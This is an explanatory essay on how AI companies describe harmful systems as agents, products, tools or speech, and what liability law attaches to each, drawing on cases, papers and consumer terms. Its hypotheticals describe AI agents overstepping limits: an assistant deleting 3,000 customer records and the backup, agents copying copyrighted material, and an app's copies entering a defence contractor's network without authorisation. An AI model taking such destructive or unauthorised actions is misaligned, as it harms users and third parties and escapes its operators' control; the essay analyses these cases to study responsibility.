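# Corporate incentives to describe AI systems as autonomous agents or as products

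## Background: four ways to describe a harmful AI system and what the law attaches to each

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, the company behind it has to explain what happened to customers, reporters and perhaps a court. How the company describes the system matters because liability, the legal duty to answer for a harm and usually pay for it, depends partly on what kind of thing the system is and who controlled it. Companies have described AI systems as autonomous actors, products, tools that users control and sources of speech. In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) accuses companies of switching between these descriptions as it suits them. He says they attribute a harmful output to the machine itself, blame the user for misuse or argue that no sensible person would have relied on it, but claim the same output is protected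 speech when a state or a plaintiff tries to hold them responsible for it.

That accusation makes claims about what a company said, what it stood to gain, and whether it said it for that gain. What the company said is usually on record. Its motive is much harder to establish, because a description that benefits the company may also be accurate. The gain depends on the law, so identifying which description benefits the company requires knowing some law.

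### One deletion, four descriptions

In a hypothetical case, a furniture shop keeps its customer records in an online bookkeeping program with an AI assistant that can change files by itself. The firm that offers the program is the deployer, the company that puts the AI model to use. A separate company, the developer, built the model, though one company can be both. A shop employee types an instruction to clear out the old accounts. The assistant deletes the records of 3,000 customers, most of them current, and then deletes the backup copy.

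| Description | Who bears the blame | Legal rule in play |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framing: the assistant decided to delete the records | The assistant, which nobody can sue, unless a company answers for what it did | Negligence, with a fight over foreseeability; vicarious liability, if it can apply to software |
| Product framing: the software was defective | The developer, and possibly the deployer that sold it on | Strict product liability |
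| Tool framing: the employee gave a bad instruction | The shop | The user's own negligence, and the contract |
| Speech framing: the assistant's output was expression | Nobody, if the protection holds | The First Amendment; Section 230 |

The facts are the same in every row. A judge would decide which rules apply and would not be bound by the company's public description of the system. The judge might well apply different rules to different defendants.

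### Negligence and foreseeability

Negligence is the default rule for accidental harm. The injured party must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the damage, as Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. The Learned Hand test, named after an American judge, is one traditional way to decide what care was reasonable. Herbosch (2025) explains in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that under this test a defendant is liable only if preventing the harm would have cost less than the expected loss. In symbols, this is B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss.

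Suppose that a confirmation step before every mass deletion would have cost the developer $50,000, and that deletions like the shop's would cause $10 million of losses across all customers. If the chance of those losses was 2 per cent, the expected loss was $200,000 and leaving the step out was negligent. If the chance was 0.1 per cent, the expected loss was $10,000 and leaving it out was not negligent. The result therefore depends heavily on how likely the behaviour looked beforehand, so a claim that the system did something nobody expected can help the developer's defence.

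Lawyers call this question foreseeability: whether a reasonable company would have expected this kind of harm. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a thoroughly tested household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. The makers could argue that the injury was unforeseeable, but English courts count even very small risks as foreseeable, and the family need not show that anyone could have predicted the exact mechanism. It is enough that a machine moving around the same rooms as a baby might hurt the baby somehow. By the same reasoning, it is foreseeable that an AI assistant with permission to delete files might delete the wrong ones. The makers may still avoid liability if they took all reasonable precautions, because they would then have breached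 no duty. That is a stronger defence than saying they never expected the harm.

The claimant must also prove causation, normally by showing that the damage would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. A defendant can reply that a separate event, known as an intervening cause, broke the chain of causation. The Law Commission notes that a company might try to argue that an AI system's unpredicted output was such an event. This argument is the legal basis of the autonomy defence, which claims that a defendant is not liable because the AI caused the harm by itself. Some legislatures have now barred this defence.

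Causation is harder to prove when even the developer may be unable to explain why a model produced a given output, but in some cases courts infer carelessness from the accident itself. For example, a court need not examine the underlying data to find fault when an autonomous car runs a red light, according to Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in the Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice, where a patient who lost a chance of recovery receives the total damages multiplied by the probability that the doctor's failure caused the harm.

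Describing an AI system as a tool matters legally because users can be negligent too. Most American courts weigh the fault of both sides and reduce the damages accordingly. If the shop lost $100,000 and a jury put 30 per cent of the fault on its vague instruction, the shop would recover $70,000. At 60 per cent, it would recover $40,000 in some states and nothing in those that bar recovery by a claimant who was more at fault than the defendant. Herbosch thinks the user's share should grow with the user's ability to understand the risk. A doctor who knows a diagnostic tool's error rate and relies on it blindly has much less excuse than a passenger in a self-driving car. The shop's position would depend on what the bookkeeping firm had told it and on its contract, which may divide the risk differently.

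### Strict liability and the two meanings of "product"

Product liability works differently. Under a strict rule the injured party need not prove that anyone was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect did the damage. Gabison and Xian set out the three kinds of defect that American law recognises:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the normal production process, and it affects one item or one batch.
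- A design defect is present in every copy. The usual test, called risk-utility, requires the claimant to point to an alternative design that would have been safer, practical and affordable.
- A warning defect, or failure to warn, exists where the maker could not design a risk away and did not tell users enough about it.

The shop would probably plead defective design and inadequate warning. A safer design would have required confirmation before a mass deletion or kept the backup out of the assistant's reach, and an adequate warning would have stated that the assistant could delete records without asking. The shop could sue any company in the supply chain, including the deployer.

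However, strict liability is less strict here than its name suggests. Harmful AI outputs usually stem from training, so Herbosch points out that courts would tend to treat them as design defects. The risk-utility test for such defects brings back much of the inquiry into reasonable care. Herbosch would like courts to treat poor training data like a manufacturing defect, so that liability without fault would apply. Ryan Calo, another law professor quoted by Axios, doubts that American courts will impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. American courts also generally limit product liability to personal injury and property damage, and leave purely financial loss to contract law. The deleted records in the invented case don't fit neatly into either category.

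It is also unsettled whether software is a product. It resembles goods in some respects and a professional service in others, and Gabison and Xian describe the classification as a question of fact for each case. If the assistant is a service, the shop must normally prove negligence. The European Union has moved towards treating software as a product. Axios reports that a directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

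The word "product" therefore has two meanings, which readers often confuse. In ordinary speech, calling an AI system "just a product" suggests an ordinary commercial object with no mind or will of its own. In law, "product" is the category that can make the maker pay without proof of carelessness. A company may therefore welcome the word in an interview and resist it in court. Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, told a federal court in Florida that it offered a service and so lay outside product-liability law. By Schneier's account, the judge did not accept this argument. A company that uses the word in public and rejects it in court has not necessarily contradicted itself, because the two statements can be about different things. The combination is still useful to the company because it reassures the public while giving the court a reason to apply the milder rule.

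### Vicarious liability and legal personhood

Vicarious liability makes one party legally responsible for another's acts because of their relationship. The standard example is employment. If a taxi company's employee hits a pedestrian while driving a passenger, the pedestrian can sue the company as well as the driver, even if the company chose and supervised the driver with care. On its face, this rule should make it risky for companies to describe AI systems as agents, because if an assistant acts like an employee, the company in the employer's position should pay for the harm it causes.

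A person can be vicariously liable only if someone else is liable first, and no legal system now treats an AI system as a person that can be sued. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts backed by the British government, applied this reasoning to English law in its 2026 statement on *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability* (2026), the panel concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI tool does, though an employer can be vicariously liable for a human employee who misuses one. The statement does not bind courts, but judges are likely to consult it.

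Existing legal duties narrow this gap. Some duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, stay with whoever owes them. The Taskforce thinks that a party with such a duty would probably be liable for harm done by an AI even if its decision to use the AI was not careless. American courts also hold employers liable for their own failures in choosing and supervising workers, and Gabison and Xian would extend both this rule and the rule on duties that stay with their owner to companies that delegate work to AI. The Taskforce's statement also links autonomy to greater liability. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own. A developer that stresses its system's independence may therefore be describing a feature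 that increases its own liability.

Granting AI systems legal personality would change this. The law already recognises juristic persons, such as companies, that can own property and be sued. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), an extended argument against AI personhood, reports that at least four American states explicitly prohibit it, while Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run alone. Argentina's government has gone further by proposing a law to give AI legal personality. *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (ABC Color, 2026) reports experts' criticism that the plan has no precedent anywhere in the world. The proposal was still a bill in late September. *Milei Wants Argentina to Be the First Home for AI-Run Firms* (Lopez, 2026) notes that an earlier draft kept a human in charge.

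The economic objection to AI personhood is that a legal person with no money cannot pay damages. Claudio Zucca, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability, the rule that shields a company's owners from its debts. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could spread risky work across many of them, each with almost no assets. If the deleting assistant were such an entity, the furniture shop could win its case and collect nothing.

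### Speech and platform immunity

The speech framing depends mostly on American law. The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish expression, and courts extend that limit to private lawsuits in which a damages award would penalise protected speech. Exceptions include fraud and many cases of defamation. Schneier cites a 2017 Massachusetts case in which a young woman was convicted of manslaughter because her calls and messages had pressed her boyfriend towards suicide. Someone may therefore still be legally responsible for a chatbot's words even if they count as speech.

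Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can sue the user but generally not the network. A company that helped to create or develop the content, even in part, loses the protection for it. A chatbot's developer may struggle to claim this protection because its own model composed the sentences, though it might argue that the answer merely rearranges the user's prompt and other people's writing. Schneier makes the related point that a chatbot's output has no human author, whereas a social media platform could at least point to one.

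Neither protection fits the furniture shop's case. The assistant produced text when it issued a command, but the shop's complaint is about missing files, not anything the assistant expressed. Speech arguments are strongest when the words themselves did the harm, as in defamation or dangerous advice, and they weaken as AI systems move from answering questions to operating other software.

### Three meanings of "agent"

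In engineering, an agent is software that takes actions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines a rational agent as one that selects the action expected to maximise a performance measure, given its evidence and built-in knowledge. A program that books flights can meet this definition, since it doesn't require a conscience. The bookkeeping assistant is also an agent in this sense.

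In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, under the principal's control, and who can change the principal's legal position, for instance by signing a contract. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, drawn from an influential summary of American law, gives this capacity to "any person". The Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. A legal agent also owes the principal a fiduciary duty, which Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains as an obligation to act in the principal's best interests. *AI Agents are not ready* objects that the law assumes one principal and one agent, while in practice control over an AI agent is spread across the company that trained the model, the company that built the application, the suppliers of its tools and data, and the user. Desai and Riedl conclude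 that AI agents are "fundamentally software", and they use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, without treating the software as a legal agent.

In ethics, an agent is a being that can deserve blame. Philosophers disagree about the exact conditions, but they commonly require some grasp of right and wrong and an ability to respond to reasons. Schneier similarly describes the speaker presumed by free-speech law as someone who can be persuaded, shamed or jailed. As far as anyone knows, shaming or jailing an AI bookkeeping assistant would not matter to it.

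The statement "the agent deleted the records" can be technically accurate and still mislead. An engineer will understand it as identifying the component that issued the command, but a customer may think it settles who was at fault and stop asking who gave the agent access to the backup.

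## Theory: when each description benefits a developer

The way a developer describes an AI system can change what it pays in damages, how strictly governments regulate it, how many customers it wins, what investors expect of it and how the public regards it. These effects often conflict. A claim that a system works without human help may attract customers and alarm a regulator. A simple sum gives the net benefit of a description:

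net benefit = gain in sales, investment and reputation − added damages − added cost of regulation

Any of these terms can be negative, so a description that lowers expected damages adds to the benefit.

Different audiences mostly hear different descriptions. Customers see advertisements, investors hear forecasts, judges read legal filings, and reporters receive a statement soon after an accident. A developer can therefore give each audience the description that works best with it, at least until someone compares them. But a developer advertises long before most accidents happen, and by the time it needs a legal defence it can't withdraw what it told its customers.

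### Expected damages: a worked example

Expected damages are the size of an award multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose an AI system causes $10 million of harm. Every figure below is illustrative.

| Situation | Assumption | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, no particular description | 60% chance that the court finds fault | $6m |
| Negligence, agent framing | The chance falls to 30% | $3m |
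| Negligence, agent framing after the company publicly predicted such behaviour | The chance rises to 70% | $7m |
| Negligence, tool framing | 60% chance of fault, but the user bears 40% of the loss | $3.6m |
| Negligence, speech framing | 20% chance that free-speech law bars the claim; otherwise 60% chance of fault | $4.8m |
| Strict liability, any description | 80% chance that the claimant proves a defect and causation | $8m |

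In the second row, describing the system as an agent saves the company $3 million because the court may accept that no reasonable company would have expected the behaviour. If the company had publicly predicted the behaviour, the same description costs $1 million more than saying nothing, because the claimant can quote the prediction and the company's own account of the accident confirms that it came true.

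Under strict liability the claimant need not prove fault, so the company gains little by arguing that the behaviour surprised it. Describing the system as an agent may even hurt the company, because saying that the system ignored its built-in limits comes close to admitting a defect. If that raised the chance of losing to 90 per cent, expected damages would be $9 million. A developer might also fight over the legal category, since keeping the system out of product liability would cut expected damages in this example from $8 million to $6 million. Real cases often fall between the two regimes, because applying the test for design defects involves judging how careful the developer was.

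A company could profit from marketing that it knows will weaken its legal defence, because the extra sales can outweigh the added liability. Suppose that advertising the system as able to work unsupervised earns an extra $5 million a year but raises the damages expected after an accident from $6 million to $7 million. If the chance of an accident is 10 per cent a year, the advertising adds only $100,000 a year to expected damages.

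### When each description helps and when it costs

Describing an AI system as an autonomous agent lowers the developer's damages when the claimant must prove fault and the behaviour looks unforeseeable. It also raises sales when customers are paying for capability, since a system that can surprise its makers sounds powerful. The description hurts the developer under strict liability, when the developer had earlier warnings of the behaviour, or when the audience fears losing control of AI. A regulator who hears that a model chose to break a rule may demand testing or a licence before the next release. Business customers who want software that works unsupervised may still reject software described as disobeying instructions.

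**Product framing** has nearly the opposite effects of agent framing. A company can use it to present a failure to the public as an ordinary fault that engineers can repair, whereas a system that chose to do harm might choose to do it again. The company can also use it to argue that existing safety rules are enough. The framing hurts the developer in court if the judge applies strict liability, but less so for purely financial losses, which usually fall under a contract that the developer wrote.

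Describing a system as a tool helps a developer most when the user gave a specific instruction, understood the risk and had a real chance to stop the system. The argument is weak if the developer marketed the system as needing no supervision. Blaming the user may also save money in one lawsuit but lose business elsewhere, since the user is often the customer.

**Speech framing** can end a case before a court examines the developer's conduct, which saves the developer legal costs as well as damages. It helps mainly in the United States and mainly when words caused the harm. But if the output is the company's own expression, the company has trouble attributing it to an independent machine or claiming Section 230 immunity.

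Agent framing and tool framing also conflict, because the more independently the system acted, the less the user controlled it. A defendant may still plead both in the alternative, but the claimant can use each argument against the other.

### The responsibility gap

A serious philosophical argument supports agent framing. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. On this view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the user through an operating manual, which specifies how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because exploding is not part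 of a candle's normal operation. This reasoning also supports tool framing when the machine does what its maker specified.

A machine that learns while in use no longer has a fixed specification. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting causes a large financial loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted that particular delay, and mistakes are part of how the system learns. In another example, a robot pet discovers that galloping saves battery power and then injures a child. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that the old ways of assigning responsibility will leave a gap.

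The argument is strongest for particular actions and weaker for kinds of harm. Nobody may have predicted the gallop, but anyone selling a mobile robot to families could predict collisions with children. The Law Commission's example of the cleaning robot relied on the same distinction. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system without adequate warnings. He treats this as a separate point, but an injured person could base a whole lawsuit on it. Whether a system learns after sale also matters, because a developer that fixes a model's parameters before release can test the version customers will use, though not every situation they will create.

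*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a legal version of the gap. A user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request is lawful and too general to count as copying. The user does not know about the infringement, which weakens a claim of contributory liability, and cannot supervise the agents, which weakens a claim of vicarious liability. The developer can argue that its system has many lawful uses. The system's autonomy therefore helps both the user and the developer defend against liability.

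Mukherjee and Chang chose an example with an innocent instruction and minimal supervision, so it shows the defence at its strongest. They still reject the idea that responsibility should disappear. They would have courts examine the system's goals as evidence of human intent, its predictions as evidence of what people could foresee, and its safety design as evidence of the care people took. A causal map would then trace the harm to developers, deployers and users without making the AI a legal person.

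### Kiener's reply: too many responsible people

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, where others may properly ask someone to explain and justify their conduct. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

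Kiener's central example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver took proper care, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation, even if it is only that he did his best. Kiener distinguishes this duty to answer from strict liability, which applies even when a defendant proves he took care. The lorry driver can avoid blame and legal redress by showing that he was careful, but he still owes the parents an explanation.

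Kiener then imagines a self-driving car whose software speeds up when its sensors detect a clear road. It speeds up in a brief gap in fog, when conditions are not safe, which the engineer, Carol, did not intend. The owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. One person's responsibility does not cancel another's, so Carol and Dan are both answerable, and the testers, interface designers, safety consultants and executives may be too.

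This is a good reply to a company that offers "the model did it" as a complete explanation. It is a weaker reply to the financial incentive in the worked example, because a duty to explain doesn't require the company to pay. Kiener also recognises that holding everyone answerable is unfeasible, while picking out a few people is arbitrary and unjust. A developer could exploit this dilemma without lying, since it can nearly always name another contributor.

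Critics may object that answerability without blame is not the kind of responsibility Matthias thought was missing. Kiener answers that a gap exists only where people lack a form of responsibility they need, and he doubts that they would still need blame once a fair system of answering existed. Victims who want compensation may disagree. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) reach a similar doubt about the gap by arguing that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility rather than in advanced technology.

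### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, offer a test for when someone uses a machine to escape giving an account. They define agency laundering by five conditions, all of which must hold. Applied to a company, they are:

1. The company is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It gives a process, person or machine a causal role in that area.
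3. It presents that process as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. It thereby obscures how far it caused the outcome itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for events for which it is responsible.

The model case is a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. She appoints a committee of people she knows will vote to abolish it, then tells angry colleagues that the committee decided. If she had appointed the committee because she sincerely believed in shared government, the same vote would not involve laundering, even if she had foreseen the result. She would owe her colleagues an explanation of why she delegated the decision, and she could give an honest one.

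Rubel and colleagues apply the test to two similar practices at the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber's app told drivers when they were close to an earnings goal, which encouraged them to keep driving. The company openly explained the purpose, so this was not laundering. The app also predicted periods of higher "surge" fares. Drivers travelled to the busy area, their arrival increased supply, and the higher fares sometimes vanished. Rubel and colleagues count this second practice as laundering because Uber's chief executive at the time attributed prices to the market, although Uber had designed the pricing system and sent the messages.

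In the bookkeeping example from the previous section, saying that the assistant decided to delete the records need not be laundering. The company could also explain why the assistant had access to the backup, what tests it ran on the assistant and why it didn't require confirmation. If the company offered the assistant's decision as the whole explanation, it would probably meet the fifth condition.

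The test depends on first deciding what the company must account for, and people will disagree about that. Rubel and colleagues also argue that a manufacturer can launder its agency by claiming a responsibility gap, for instance by saying that its toy's learning process was too opaque for it to anticipate an injury. They leave open whether genuine gaps exist, and if they do, a manufacturer might describe one truthfully. It would still owe an explanation of why it sold a toy whose behaviour it could not predict, and the laundering charge is most convincing when the manufacturer withholds that explanation.

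### The moral crumple zone

Companies can also protect a system by blaming a person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares some human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In Elish's account, an operator with little control over an automated system takes the moral and legal blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen by accident or by design.

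Elish's main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the auxiliary gauge the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error in their early headlines, drawing on press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator.

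An employer that blames an employee normally still has to pay damages, because of vicarious liability. But blaming the employee can protect the design of the system, the managers who approved it and the prospects of selling more like it. If the human in the loop is an outside customer, describing the system as a tool can shift the damages to that customer as well. Elish also cites the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, after which the safety driver faced possible criminal charges. These cases show how the pattern works, but a few well-known accidents cannot establish how common it is, or that a company planned it.

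### Would legal personhood help or hide the developer?

Agent framing would become more valuable to a developer if courts could hold an AI system itself liable, because the developer could point to the system as the defendant. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, opposed such liability in an article with the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Tom Grant. *How do we hold AI itself accountable?*, Bryson's short version of that article, argues that human justice works for societies of organisms like ourselves. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) summarises the three writers' objection as "responsibility laundering", in which people shelter behind autonomous proxies.

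Suppose the system that caused the $10 million loss in the worked example is a legal person with $200,000 in assets, and the law bars claims against its developer and owner. With a 60 per cent chance of liability, expected damages fall from $6 million to $120,000. Personhood gives much less protection if the claimant can still sue the developer for its own carelessness, or if the entity must carry $10 million of insurance.

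Supporters of limited legal identity think it could make people easier to find. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI app to improve a home internet connection. The app creates seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and an outside mapping service. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one authorised the connection.

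Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each official action would carry a digital certificate linking it to the corporation and so to its owners. The A-corp would also own the money and computing power its AI managers need, so a damages award would hinder their goals. Arbel and colleagues expect this to make the managers take precautions, even if they do not care about the law for its own sake.

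The identification part of this proposal addresses a real problem, since a claimant cannot sue an owner nobody can find. The incentive part is a prediction about how future systems will respond to losing resources. Under the proposal, owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have averted, so they would still gain by describing the AI managers as agents that acted unpredictably.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can divide. An AI system might be open to lawsuits, for example, without gaining the right to vote. They cite maritime law as a precedent, since a claimant can sue a ship itself and a court can seize and sell it if the owner does not appear. They would apply similar treatment to an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after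 its owner dies. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit from rules that make AI systems defendants. However, their example concerns agents with no identifiable owner, and their argument needs an answer regardless of where the researchers work.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, read the maritime precedent differently. They say a lawsuit against a ship or cargo gives the court power over property whose owner is absent or unknown, but does not make the object responsible. The normal rule is that people are responsible for harm done through objects. The three authors think this rule may be hard to apply to some future AI systems, but their reading suggests that a court could seize an ownerless agent's funds without treating the agent as a wrongdoer.

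Some schemes fall in between. Ning and Ding would keep stronger product liability for simple systems and reserve a qualified form of personhood for future systems with deep social roles and long-term goals. *Beyond Personhood* (2025) reports the view that limited standing in high-risk uses could help assign liability and deter negligent design, and the fear that it would shield humans from liability. The effect depends on who must fund the entity and whether the developer remains liable.

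### What restrains inconsistent descriptions

A developer that tells customers one thing and a court another takes several risks, one of which is discovery, the process by which each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. Suppose the company in the worked example predicted the behaviour in an internal memo rather than in public. Agent framing then costs $3 million in expected damages if the memo stays hidden and $7 million if it comes out. With an even chance of disclosure, the average is $5 million, still less than the $6 million the company would expect to pay without that framing. Agent framing stops saving money only when the chance of disclosure reaches 75 per cent.

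Estoppel can prevent a party from going back on an earlier position. Under judicial estoppel, a court may stop a company that won one case with an argument from relying on a clearly inconsistent argument in another. This rule does not usually apply to statements in advertisements or interviews, though a claimant may be able to use them as evidence. Another form of estoppel protects people who reasonably relied on a company's statement and were harmed as a result. American courts let defendants plead inconsistent defences in the alternative, so a company may argue that its system is not a product and that, if it is one, it has no defect.

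Securities law penalises materially false or misleading statements to investors, and consumer law penalises deceptive advertising. A company that tells investors its system works without supervision, while telling users they must check every result, may have to explain the difference to a regulator. Under both kinds of law, specific false claims are easier to penalise than vague enthusiasm, so calling a system "intelligent" is much safer than stating a false error rate.

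### Why a benefit does not prove a motive

A description that helps a company may simply be true. Rubel and colleagues accept that Facebook was truthful when it said it had never intended or anticipated that advertisers could target anti-Semitic users through its automated categories, but they still judge the explanation inadequate. A company can therefore meet their definition of laundering without lying. Inconsistencies among a company's advertisements, safety reports and legal filings may also reflect poor coordination, since different employees may write them.

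A statement that sincere and strategic companies would both make is weak evidence of motive. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be either. If a sincere company would describe its system as an agent after 80 per cent of such accidents and a strategic one after 90 per cent, hearing that description raises the probability that the company is strategic only from 50 to about 53 per cent. A message in which executives choose a description for its legal effect would be far stronger evidence. So would a description that changed with the audience while the facts stayed the same, especially if the same people approved each version. A company gives some evidence of sincerity if it keeps to its description when doing so harms its interests, for example by admitting that it had predicted the behaviour.

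## Marketing and terms of service: what companies advertise and what their contracts say

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, personal AI agents that keep working on a user's projects and errands in the background. *Introducing dots*, the launch announcement, called them "always-on agents built to handle everything" and included a section headed "Dots can work on their own". The next day ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of companies' terms, recorded new rules about dots in OpenAI's contract. OpenAI's current *Service terms* (2026), dated 13 November, make the user responsible for the actions a dot takes and the content it shares on the user's behalf. The user must also give clear instructions, set limits and review what the dot does. If a dot makes a mistaken purchase, the user has to raise the error with the bank or payment provider.

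OpenAI therefore advertises dots as independent workers, while its terms treat them as tools whose results belong to the user. The two descriptions don't flatly contradict each other, because the launch announcement also has a section headed "You're always in control", which covers permissions and the approval of actions. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, a dot notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, but starts a refund request only after the user approves.

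The conflict is sharper when a dot acts on its own initiative. OpenAI advertises that dots find ways to help "before you ask", but users can't give clear instructions for tasks they haven't thought of. OpenAI could reply that users choose a dot's access and authority, and so are responsible for what it does, much as an employer answers for an employee who shows initiative. But users have less control than an employer, who can retrain or dismiss the employee, because they can withdraw a dot's permissions but cannot inspect or retrain its underlying model.

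### How companies advertise agents

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) says that ChatGPT "now thinks and acts" and completes tasks "using its own computer". The company's pitch to large companies is more restrained. When OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, a product for customer service and internal work, it promised agents that take "approved actions" and improve without the customer giving up control. Corporate buyers have to explain failures to their own customers and auditors, so control may be a stronger selling point for them than for individual users.

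Other developers have made similar claims. Microsoft's 2025 Work Trend Index, an annual report on office life, predicted that agents would join teams as "digital colleagues". Google called its programming assistant Jules an autonomous agent when it opened Jules to the public in May 2025, and distinguished it from tools that only help a programmer type. Anthropic named a desktop agent Cowork in January 2026 and compared using it to leaving messages for a coworker. In the same announcement, Anthropic warned that the agent could delete files if instructed to.

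When a company advertises software as a "colleague", a buyer may take the word to mean that the software can do the job, or that it will answer for its mistakes, as human colleagues do for some of theirs. An AI agent can't answer for its mistakes, and the contracts determine who does.

### What consumers agree to

All five of the large American developers compared here supply their consumer services "as is", which disclaims promises the law would otherwise read into a sale, such as that what is sold is of reasonable quality and fit for its purpose. The terms differ more in how much the company would pay if held liable and in how directly they address agents. The entries for SpaceXSI, the current name of Grok's developer xAI, are based on its *Terms of Service* (2026). Those for OpenAI are based on its *Terms of Use* (2026) and service terms, and those for Anthropic on its *Consumer Terms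 of Service* (2025). The Google and Microsoft entries describe those companies' general consumer agreements, which cover many services besides AI.

| Company and date of terms | Liability cap | Who answers for outputs | Who answers for an agent's actions | Indemnity owed to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January and November 2026 | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | User | User, including purchases | From businesses only |
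| Anthropic, October 2025 | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | User relies on them at own risk | User, for "all Actions" | From every user |
| SpaceXSI, October 2026 | Amount paid or $100, whichever is greater | User | User, including dealings with banks | From every user |
| Google, May 2024 | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | User relies on them at own risk | No separate rule in the general terms | From business users |
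| Microsoft, September 2025 | One month's fee, or $10 if the service is free | User | No separate rule in the general terms | User must handle third-party claims over AI use |

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually including legal costs. Under Anthropic's and SpaceXSI's terms, an individual user could therefore owe the developer money if the agent they use harms a stranger who then sues the developer. OpenAI asks for an indemnity only from businesses and organisations.

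The caps are small compared with the losses an agent can cause. Suppose a user has paid $20 a month for two years and an agent makes a non-refundable $4,000 booking for the wrong dates. The most the user could recover is $240 from OpenAI or Google, $120 from Anthropic and $20 from Microsoft. SpaceXSI's cap refers to the amount paid without mentioning a period, so the limit might be $480. The user would need a valid claim to recover even these sums, and it is doubtful that they have one if the contract also makes them responsible for the booking.

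Customers may recover even less for lost files. OpenAI and SpaceXSI both exclude damages for loss of data, where the law allows. Anthropic excludes direct as well as indirect damages, "even if the damages are foreseeable", and then adds the cap in case the exclusion fails. In a negligence claim by the company's own customer, a valid exclusion of this kind would make it irrelevant whether anyone could have predicted the harm, so the company would have no need to describe the system as surprising.

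One paragraph of SpaceXSI's terms describes its AI both as an autonomous agent and as a product. It defines "Agentic Actions" as "autonomous actions on your behalf", such as running code, sending messages, changing files and dealing with financial institutions, but it makes the user responsible for them and declines to guarantee their accuracy, safety or legality. In the next paragraph, the user accepts liability for the actions "you direct". It is unclear how this applies to an action that nobody directed. Courts often interpret an ambiguous standard contract against the company that wrote it, so a customer could argue that they are not liable for such an action.

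Microsoft's October 2025 terms for the consumer version of Copilot, its AI assistant, went further. They told users that Copilot was "for entertainment purposes only" and that they should not rely on it for important advice. After reporters noticed the phrase in 2026, Microsoft called it a leftover from Copilot's early days as a search companion and promised to change it. That explanation is plausible because companies often forget to update old terms, so a mismatch between a company's marketing and its terms may not be deliberate.

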